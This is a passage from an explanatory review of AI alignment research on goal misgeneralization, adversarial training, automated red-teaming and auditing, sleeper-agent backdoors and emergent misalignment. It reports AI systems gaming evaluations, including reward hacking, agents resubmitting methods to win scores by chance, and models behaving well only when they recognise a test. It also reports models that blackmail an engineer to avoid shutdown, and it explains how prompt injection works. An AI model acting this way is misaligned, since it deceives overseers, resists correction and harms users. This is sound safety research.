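They compared domain randomization with two methods that select levels by regret. Prioritized level replay draws random levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent then trains only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of its training levels and stores a copy if its regret is high. In the main experiments, ACCEL could change the walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese's position.

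Both methods need a value for regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated in two ways. The first subtracted the agent's current average reward from the best achievable reward, which they calculated exactly by finding the shortest path through the maze. The second replaced the best achievable reward with the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in the level, which requires no special knowledge of the game.

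Domain randomization needed at least the shares shown in the table. Below them, the agents increasingly pursued the proxy goal but still performed well in the usual training levels. In distinguishing levels, they often reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so their low scores were not due to incompetence.

Selecting levels by regret usually worked better than domain randomization. In Cheese in the Corner with 1% distinguishing levels, every regret-based method learned the intended goal, while domain randomization failed. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact calculation, learned the intended goal in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. In almost every setting, the adversaries used distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the original distribution, which raised p in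 the formula D = p · s.

The share that domain randomization requires depends partly on how easily the agent can learn the proxy. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, six parts of the agent's input showed where the dish was, and only one showed the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the six to one, all methods became fairly resistant to the wrong goal even at small shares. Adding parts for the dish made domain randomization much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

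Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. This broadly fits the mixture model, in which selection slows as the reward gap shrinks.

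An agent with a good average score can still fail in particular cases. In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the stronger methods succeeded in more positions, but some agents still had blind spots where they did not reliably get the cheese.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when regret was estimated from the agent's own best result. In this game, the agent needs a key to open each chest but earns reward only for the chests. In the usual levels, keys are scarce and collecting them early wastes little time. When there are ten keys and only three chests, an agent that goes after every key wastes more.

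The estimate fails because it relies on the agent sometimes doing well by luck. Suppose a level has three reachable chests, but the agent spends so much time collecting keys that it opens only one on every attempt. The estimated regret is then zero, although the true regret is about two chests. In the usual levels, chests are plentiful and lucky results are more common, so the estimates are higher. The adversary therefore favours levels where collecting keys does little harm. ACCEL suffers more than simple replay, apparently because it can also copy the levels it wrongly ranks highly.

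ACCEL also succeeded in this game when it used the exact calculation. But to find the best achievable reward, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. This is feasible on a small grid, but designers have no comparable way to find the best possible outcome of most real tasks.

Other common ways of ranking levels have a similar weakness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. A standard score for this is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it never succeeds. A level where the agent always follows a proxy goal past the coin therefore gets the same score as an impossible one. Such a measure can find levels where the agent sometimes pursues the intended goal and sometimes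 the wrong one, but not levels where it always pursues the wrong one.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure for skills. In the paper's mazes, a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so the agent has to find a key first. Existing regret estimates tend to miss these rare, hard levels because they favour levels the agent already solves often. Methods that select from random levels also do worse as the environment grows, because useful levels become harder to find by chance.

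Mead and colleagues propose an estimate based on disappointment. A level gets a high score if the critic, the network's estimator of future reward, predicted a high reward at some point along the agent's path but the agent ended up with little. This could help with wrong goals. The CoinRun agent's critic predicted the most reward just before the end wall, so a level with the coin elsewhere would produce a large disappointment there. However, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, because they cannot otherwise tell whether it is solvable. That rule would discard the levels in which the agent always pursues the wrong goal. Their experiments test skill in solving new levels, so it is still unknown whether the estimate helps against wrong goals.

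### When training contains no distinguishing levels

In the main experiments, prioritized level replay and ACCEL both failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. Prioritized level replay can only choose among the levels it draws. ACCEL also edits levels, but its edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, or changed the number of keys and chests, so it could copy distinguishing levels but not create one from an ordinary level.

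Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL make these changes. In the cheese games, one edit to each copied level moved the cheese to a random position. In Keys and Chests, it made either the keys or the chests scarce. ACCEL could then fill its store with distinguishing levels even when the original distribution had none, and this could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. The designers do not have to know the proxy goal, but they do have to let the adversary change the relevant feature. In the cheese games, for example, the adversary must be able to move the cheese and not just the walls.

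*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a more general result about this case. Suppose the intended goal and another goal have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but sharply different ones in some new situation. If training can return any capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, it can return one that competently pursues the other goal in the new situation. Like the first theorem, this shows only that the failure is possible. Preventing it requires either a training level that distinguishes the two goals or something other than reward that makes the intended goal more likely.

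### Building the situation and getting the reward right

The second theorem assumes that designers can build distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. Building them is easy in a maze, where moving the cheese changes one entry in a grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned models of environments make a very wide range of situations available. They acknowledge that if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, other methods may be necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

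A strong adversary can do harm if the reward is wrong in the levels it selects. Suppose a version of CoinRun mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end instead of for touching the coin. The mistake would make no difference as long as the coin was at the end. If the coin was elsewhere, an agent that stopped at it would earn nothing and appear to have high regret. The adversary would then select these levels, and training would teach the agent to ignore the coin. Searching for high regret can therefore also find mistakes in the reward.

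Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the reward there. They also expect regret-based training to benefit from progress in AI, because more capable systems could be better adversaries.

### Language models as designers of environments

Language models can now write training environments, and could vary features that the designers forgot to vary. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. For each new environment, the model writes several candidate policies and the system keeps the best. The system then tests every stored policy in every stored environment and calculates the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate. The model then writes several altered environments, and the system adds the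 one where this mixture does worst.

Over many rounds, this produced increasingly difficult mazes, obstacle courses and driving scenes. A model that rewrites an environment's code can in principle change anything in it, including where the cheese is. But the adversary in COvolve minimizes the policy's reward rather than maximizing its regret, so Sygkounas and colleagues had to write checks by hand to exclude impossible mazes. They suggest using regret as a future improvement. Their policies are also programs that a language model writes, not networks that learn from reward, so the results provide little evidence about which goal a trained network would acquire.

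For agents that are language models, designing the reward is often harder than varying the environment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes ZeroGUI, in which a model that can interpret images invents tasks for an agent based on what is on a computer screen. The model then estimates the reward from screenshots of the agent's attempt. This reduces the need for people to write tasks and checks by hand. However, an agent that can make the screen look as though it has finished a task when it has not may earn full reward. Inventing more tasks would not separate the goal of finishing tasks from the goal of appearing to finish them, as long as the reward depends only on what the screen shows.

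Learned simulators could make more situations available for training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models trained to simulate, in text, the environments in which agents work, including Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. An adversary could use such a simulator to stage events that would be costly or risky on a real machine. But the simulator learned from records of past interactions, so it is probably least accurate in situations unlike those in the records. If those are the situations in which a harmful goal would lead to different behavior from the intended one, the agent may train on consequences that a real computer would never produce.

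## Searching for inputs on which the system fails and training on them

Designers of a maze can decide which features to vary, but a language model accepts any text, so nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. In adversarial training, a person or program acts as an adversary and searches for an input that makes the system misbehave. An overseer confirms that the behavior is bad, and the developers train the system on that input and others like it. The adversary then attacks the updated system, since different inputs may now make it misbehave.

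If the bad behaviour comes from a harmful goal, a successful search finds a distinguishing case. The developers can then raise p in the formula D = p · s from zero to any share of training they choose.

### The objective

Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of training as

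min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The adversary adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from a set S of permitted changes, such as altering each pixel very slightly. The inner maximum is the loss after the most damaging permitted change. E averages this loss over all pictures, and training adjusts θ to make the average as small as possible. Minimax regret has the same structure, but its adversary chooses whole levels.

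If the loss is small for every change in S, no permitted attack can fool the network, but this doesn't guarantee anything about changes outside S. The inner maximum is hard to compute, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly making small changes to the pixels in the direction that raised the loss. They started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and always ended at similar losses. This suggests that the search gets close to the worst case, although they acknowledge that isolated, much worse changes could exist. Their best network for small colour photographs classified only 46% correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

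When a single failure could be a catastrophe, an average over inputs is the wrong target. The aim becomes

min over θ of max over x in X of F(θ, x)

where F is the probability that the system does the catastrophic thing on input x, and X contains every input it could ever receive. X is far too large to search thoroughly.

### Failures that the world finds first

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided failures into benign and malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically, or does what an outside attacker wants. In a malign failure, it stays competent but works towards an unintended goal, as in goal misgeneralization. Christiano thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable even in the worst case.

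He admitted that the distinction is not always clear. A system might guess a person's preferences slightly wrong and then search very hard for the plan that best satisfies its guess. This is an error of competence, but the result works systematically against the person.

Christiano's main objection to adversarial training is that the adversary will miss some failures. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A search of about a year, or 2^25 seconds, would find 25 failures. Each doubling of the search would find only one more, so a search a million times as long would find about twenty more. The world outside the laboratory is vastly more complex than any training run, so using the system there can test it as much as that longer search would, and some of those twenty failures will turn up.

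The adversary can at least do better than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that learned to stand. One typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 random trials. To find falls faster, they trained a second network to predict which starting positions lead to a fall, using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. They drew many starting positions, tried the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. In the median case, random testing took about 3,100 times as many trials to find a fall.

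As Uesato and colleagues point out, the shortcut works only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Falling over fits that assumption well, but a harmful goal may not, because a weaker version of the system may have lacked the goal or the skill to act on it.

### Injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the first careful test of the method on a catastrophe that people can recognize but can't define in code. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. It counted as a catastrophe if the new sentence described a character being injured. The researchers, most of them at the safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a classifier to judge whether a sentence described an injury and left the writing model unchanged. The system drew sentences from the writing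 model until the classifier accepted one, so it failed whenever the classifier accepted a sentence that described an injury.

The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote deceptive examples by hand. GPT-3, an older language model, then paraphrased these to produce more. Finally, contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

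They also rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This strict threshold eliminated over half of the proposed sentences, but readers liked the remaining ones about as much as unfiltered ones.

| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
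| Injuries missed in ordinary text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, the time contractors needed to fool the classifier by hand tripled, but the fuller text of the paper gives a factor of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The classifier got no worse at its ordinary work, but a contractor could still break it in half an hour. Its failure rate on ordinary text did not measurably improve, though with only two or three misses per classifier, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

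The Redwood team later wrote that its first public account had been too positive and that it regretted the misleading impression. One of the researchers had since spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

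The team had several explanations. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline injuries, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. The classifier was also small and had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it judged more than 99% of held-out rewrites harmless, although most such rewrites contained injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the contractors' style.

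This experiment is also limited evidence for or against the method because the classifier's failures were benign in Christiano's sense. It let injuries through because it failed to understand the text. The team concluded that future tests should use catastrophes that require skill. A capable system could avoid those simply by not carrying them out, so training might remove them more easily.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

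The Redwood team also thought it should have retrained the classifier far more often, to stop contractors from reusing the same tricks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried many rounds of retraining in the board game Go. Go gives the defender unusually good conditions because the rules determine who has won and the adversary can only make legal moves.

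KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, had a known weakness. An opponent could lure it into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary that exploited this, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat every adversary it had trained against.

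They then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. It won 81% of its games, again with a ring of stones, although it did worse when KataGo searched more moves ahead. Amateur players easily learn to defend against this whole family of attacks, but KataGo had apparently learned to defend only against the variants it had faced in training.

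KataGo was still playing to win, so this failure is also benign. But it shows how misleading a record of successful defence can be when all the attackers come from the same training process.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose the adversary finds nothing. In 2019 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worked out what a clean record implies under simple assumptions. Let q be the probability that the system behaves acceptably in any one use, and treat every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean trials, high values of q become more plausible, with probability density (n + 1)q^n. The chance that the next m uses are all clean is the average of q^m under this density:

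∫ q^m · (n + 1)q^n dq = (n + 1) / (m + n + 1), with q running from 0 to 1

The chance of at least one failure is the remainder,

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean trials, this gives the following risks.

| Uses after release | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 1% |
| 1 million | About 50% |
| 100 million | About 99% |

A developer therefore needs to run many more trials than the number of times the system will be used, which is unrealistic for a product with millions of users. The figures improve if a disaster requires more than one failure. If it requires two, the 1% in the first row falls to about 0.01%.

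The uniform prior is a strong assumption because it treats a system that fails half the time as being as plausible at the outset as one that almost never fails. A developer with good reason to expect a safe system could start from a more favourable prior and get lower figures, but the extra confidence would come from that reason, not from the tests.

The formula also requires that trials and later uses be independent draws from the same distribution. An adversary violates this requirement by picking inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. A million failed attacks may therefore provide much stronger evidence than a million ordinary conversations would about the kinds of input the adversary tried, but almost no evidence about kinds it never considered.

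The assumption fails entirely if the system can tell a test from real use, because it could then behave well in every test and badly at the first real opportunity. The n clean trials would measure only how it behaves when it recognizes a test, however large n is.

A system that cannot tell testing from release could still misbehave at random, with a fixed probability each time. Suppose it picks the probability that gives it the best chance of behaving throughout testing and then misbehaving at least once after release. Hubinger calculated that the chance of misbehaviour after release is then m/(m + n), almost the same as before. If there are as many uses as trials, this is 50%, but the system also has a 50% chance of misbehaving in testing. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler loosely connected one of his team's two measures, the time an adversary needs, with a system that waits for a recognizable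 change in its situation. He connected the other, the failure rate on ordinary text, with a system that misbehaves rarely and at random.

### Estimating rare failures

Developers can learn more from each trial if they measure how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each of many queries, even when it normally refuses. They converted each probability P to a score, −log(−log P). The score that only one query in n exceeds rises roughly linearly with log n, so they fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

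*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the computation needed to estimate the individual probabilities of harmful answers. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from this altered version, and then corrects the estimate for how much less likely the original model was to give each answer.

Both methods help with failures that are rare but always possible. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Hubinger's formula relies on the same assumption. If a system misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger, and no test query contains that trigger, the estimated risk can be tiny and correct for every query tested.

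### Automated attackers

Contractors are slow and expensive, and by 2026 developers were training language models to carry out the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that specializes in prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent leak data or run a harmful command.

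In each training exercise, GPT-Red receives a malicious aim and a task that another model, the defender, is carrying out. It may alter only what a realistic attacker could reach, such as one search result, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack is valid and succeeds, while the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing its original task. Both learn from the result, so the attacks have to improve along with the defence. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many different defenders. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) had already found that a defender becomes more robust by training against an attacker that keeps learning than by training on a fixed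 set of attacks.

OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent main models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (those placed in the chat itself) and showed no loss of ordinary capabilities.

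The harder tests better show whether the defence generalizes. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's successful attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld several datasets and all attacks on coding agents. On these withheld sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

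A strong attacker also finds mistakes in the grading. In one exercise, the defender had instructions never to output special symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. If such cases stayed in training, the defender would wrongly learn to avoid Chinese. Adversaries that choose mazes by regret have the same weakness when the reward is wrong.

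GPT-Red is far more capable than Redwood's contractors, but it also searches for benign failures, since a model that obeys a hidden instruction is serving an outside attacker. Its success is only weak evidence about whether a search would find a goal the model acquired in training and pursues without any attacker.

### Automated auditors

Auditing tools come closer to searching for such goals. Petri, an open-source tool, has one language model act out long, invented scenarios with the model under test to try to elicit a given kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. Developers do not know which hidden goals a real model has, so researchers test auditors on models in which they have planted a known goal.

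*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, all also trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned them using various sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate many different prompts for the model under test. Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Behaviours learned from written documents were easier to uncover than those learned from examples of the behaviour itself. Stronger training against confession also made auditing harder. A planted behaviour is an imperfect stand-in for a goal that arises by accident, because the people who planted it know that it exists and what would count as finding it.

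What an auditor finds also depends on its instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor a description of the behaviour to look for, such as a coding agent that makes a project's checks report success without doing the work. In one condition, the auditor also received the summary of a relevant benchmark and tools for looking up real examples. The paper found that the context an auditor receives can affect what it elicits. A clean audit therefore depends partly on what the auditor was told, and its instructions can only describe behaviours that somebody has thought of.

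### AI researchers that repair known failures

AI can also automate training a failure away once someone has found it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them in runs of about 30 minutes and sharing their results.

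Each method's score was a geometric mean across three to five public benchmarks. The score fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, and kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

The best-scoring methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in Petri audits they reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because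 they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from the 39 attempts.

In a separate trial closer to real development, a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model.

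All of this depended on existing benchmarks. For each of the ten problems, people had already noticed and described the behaviour, built situations that bring it out and found a way to grade it. They had therefore met two of the three conditions for a harmful goal to lose, by supplying the distinguishing cases and the correct grades, and the agents only had to find an effective update. A harmful goal that does not affect any of the benchmarks would not change a model's scores, so the agents would have no reason to prefer a method that removes it.

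Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimize when no test exists for a failure, either because it is new or because it was too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. They suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations of systems to predict which ones the next generation will develop. They also propose a program that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. The program would shorten the time between discovery and repair, but someone would still have to find the first examples.

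## Whether punishing bad behaviour removes the goal behind it

Training a system against a known harmful behaviour usually makes that behaviour less common in the cases used for training. The system may no longer pursue the harmful goal in any situation, which is removal. Or it may have stopped pursuing the goal only in situations that resemble the penalized ones, which is narrowing.

The training reward does not show whether punishment removed the harmful goal or only narrowed it to exclude the penalized cases, because a model with the narrowed goal loses no reward on those cases. Once the goal has narrowed, the reward gap D returns to zero, so more training on the same cases does not weaken it.

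### How to tell removal from narrowing

If the system still pursues the harmful goal in even one situation, training has narrowed the goal rather than removed it. Developers cannot prove removal with the same certainty because they cannot check every situation the system might meet, so they can only test the ones where a narrowed goal would be most likely to show.

Testing a system on fresh cases from the training distribution can't show whether punishing bad behaviour removed the goal behind it. Developers learn more by testing it in a different kind of situation. For example, they can train it in conversations and then test it with access to files and email. They can also test it in situations that share features with those in which it first learned the bad behaviour.

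All such tests are less informative if the system behaves well because it recognizes them as tests. To address this, developers can make the tests look more like ordinary use or interfere with the system's internal activity. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested. If a model behaves worse after this, its good behaviour may have depended on recognizing the test, although the interference could also have damaged the model in other ways.

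### Planted triggers

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to act harmfully when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave well otherwise. Such a model might normally write secure code but add a security hole whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised examples of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could persist through all three methods. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more accurately. The models then looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

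A likely reason is that an adversary who does not know the trigger finds inputs similar enough to it to set off the behaviour by mistake. Training penalizes the model on those inputs. The model could avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by responding only to the exact trigger. Narrowing the response may be the smaller change if the model can already detect the trigger fairly well. The model in Barzdukas and colleagues' year test narrowed its refusals in a similar way.

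The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that standard safety training can leave a harmful behaviour in place. It is weaker evidence about goals that a model acquires by accident, because the researchers deliberately tied the behaviour to a trigger and an accidental goal may not depend on one.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Triggers can also form by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

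Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on insecure code and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They tested it with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. After training on all 10,000 examples, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer, and it did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

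Adding an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding exercises, raised the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none. The repair therefore narrowed the misaligned behaviour, but the remaining cases were rare even with the coding instruction.

Much more remained when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples in a single round of training.

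| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding instruction | GPT-4.1, coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the coding instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that a model trained mostly on insecure code was nearly harmless.

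In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, so the topic of fish brought out bad behaviour unrelated to recipes.

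Every fish recipe in training was poisonous and every other recipe was safe, so a model that behaves badly only around fish fits the data perfectly. The good examples could not correct its behaviour around fish because none of them involved fish. So the first condition for training to select against a harmful goal, that a distinguishing case occurs in training, failed along with the third. Developers who knew which cases were missing could fix this kind of narrowing by adding them.

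Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes a bad behaviour seem appropriate. They hope the model will learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction and not as part of its general character. The bad behaviour was taking on the persona of Adolf Hitler, which GPT-4.1 had learned from 90 answers that matched his biography. The added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying.

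Most of the resulting models gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time with that instruction and never or almost never without it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, an instruction that a developer looking for traces of the persona would be unlikely to try.

### Safety training in chats and failures with tools

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid found a similar pattern in more realistic training. Their models learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to earn reward without doing the task properly) and then began to misbehave more widely. Developers face the same question about whether later training removes this wider misbehaviour, although it started from a faulty reward and so is not goal misgeneralization.

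MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the models safety training based on human ratings, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this eliminated misbehaviour on chat tests. On some agentic tests, in which the model acts through tools, up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained. More varied safety training worked better, which suggests the difference between the chat and agentic results came at least partly from what the safety training covered.

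Inoculation prompting also worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues than for Dubiński and colleagues. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not include the training instruction, and Dubiński and colleagues found the most misbehaviour when it was included.

The training also differed in ways that probably helped. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, the models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature separately on models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers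 that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Those two runs also differed in format, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Why an earlier goal can survive

A goal can also persist through later training without any trigger, as it did in Brown and Young's maze agents. They studied 298 agents, including additional ones they trained to test their theory, and observed each in 276 new environments, one for every pair of 24 objects.

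To measure persistence, the researchers compared agents whose first goal had a certain colour or shape with agents whose training differed only in that feature. Agents valued the feature much more if it had been part of their first goal, even after a second stage of 3 million training steps that rewarded an object without it.

Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model of how preferences change. An agent assigns a value to each colour and each shape, and the value v of an object is the sum of the two. The probability that the agent goes to a lone object, instead of reaching nothing before time runs out, is

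e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on a goal moves the goal's value to a fixed target. The full model lets the agent learn some features faster than others, and lets learning about one feature affect another. Without those complications, each of the goal's two features changes by

(target − v) / 2

and every other feature keeps its value. Suppose the target is 1 and all features start at 0. The following table gives the values after two stages of training.

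| Feature or object | Blue diamond, then red cross | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First goal | 1 | 1.25 |
| Second goal | 1 | 1 |

An agent trained to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross ends up valuing both equally. If the diamond is also red, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so training adds only 0.5 to the value of the red cross, divided between red and the cross shape. The increase for red also raises the value of the red diamond, so the agent ends up valuing the old goal more than the new one.

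This is a calculation from a simplified formula, not a measurement, but it matches the effect of shared features that Brown and Young observed in their agents. Their full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred about 88% of the time. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right about 77% of the time, so the earlier stage mattered.

None of this shows that a goal survives punishment. The agents in the persistence measurements trained in mazes with only one object, so their old preference never reduced their reward. D, as defined for selection, was therefore zero for the old goal throughout the second stage.

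Brown and Young's formula also covers mazes that contain a distractor, an object that earns no reward. If the old goal appears as a distractor in the second stage, training lowers the values of its features. It lowers them most while the agent often goes to the distractor and less as the agent learns not to, so some of the old preference may remain.

The pressure also acts only on the distractor's features. If the old goal is a blue diamond and the distractor is a blue plus sign, the simplified formula lowers the value of blue but not of the diamond shape. An agent could then avoid every blue object in training and still head for a red diamond later. This is a small-scale version of narrowing, and developers would need a diamond-shaped distractor to correct it.

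Brown and Young trained some agents with distractors, and the model predicted those agents' preferences far better than chance, even when it was fitted only to agents trained without distractors. However, they measured persistence only in the agents trained without distractors, so how much of an old goal survives a direct penalty is still unknown, even in these mazes.

### Training on cases like the test

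Developers of language models can often build many cases that resemble a known failure. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then tried to train this behaviour out of its own models.

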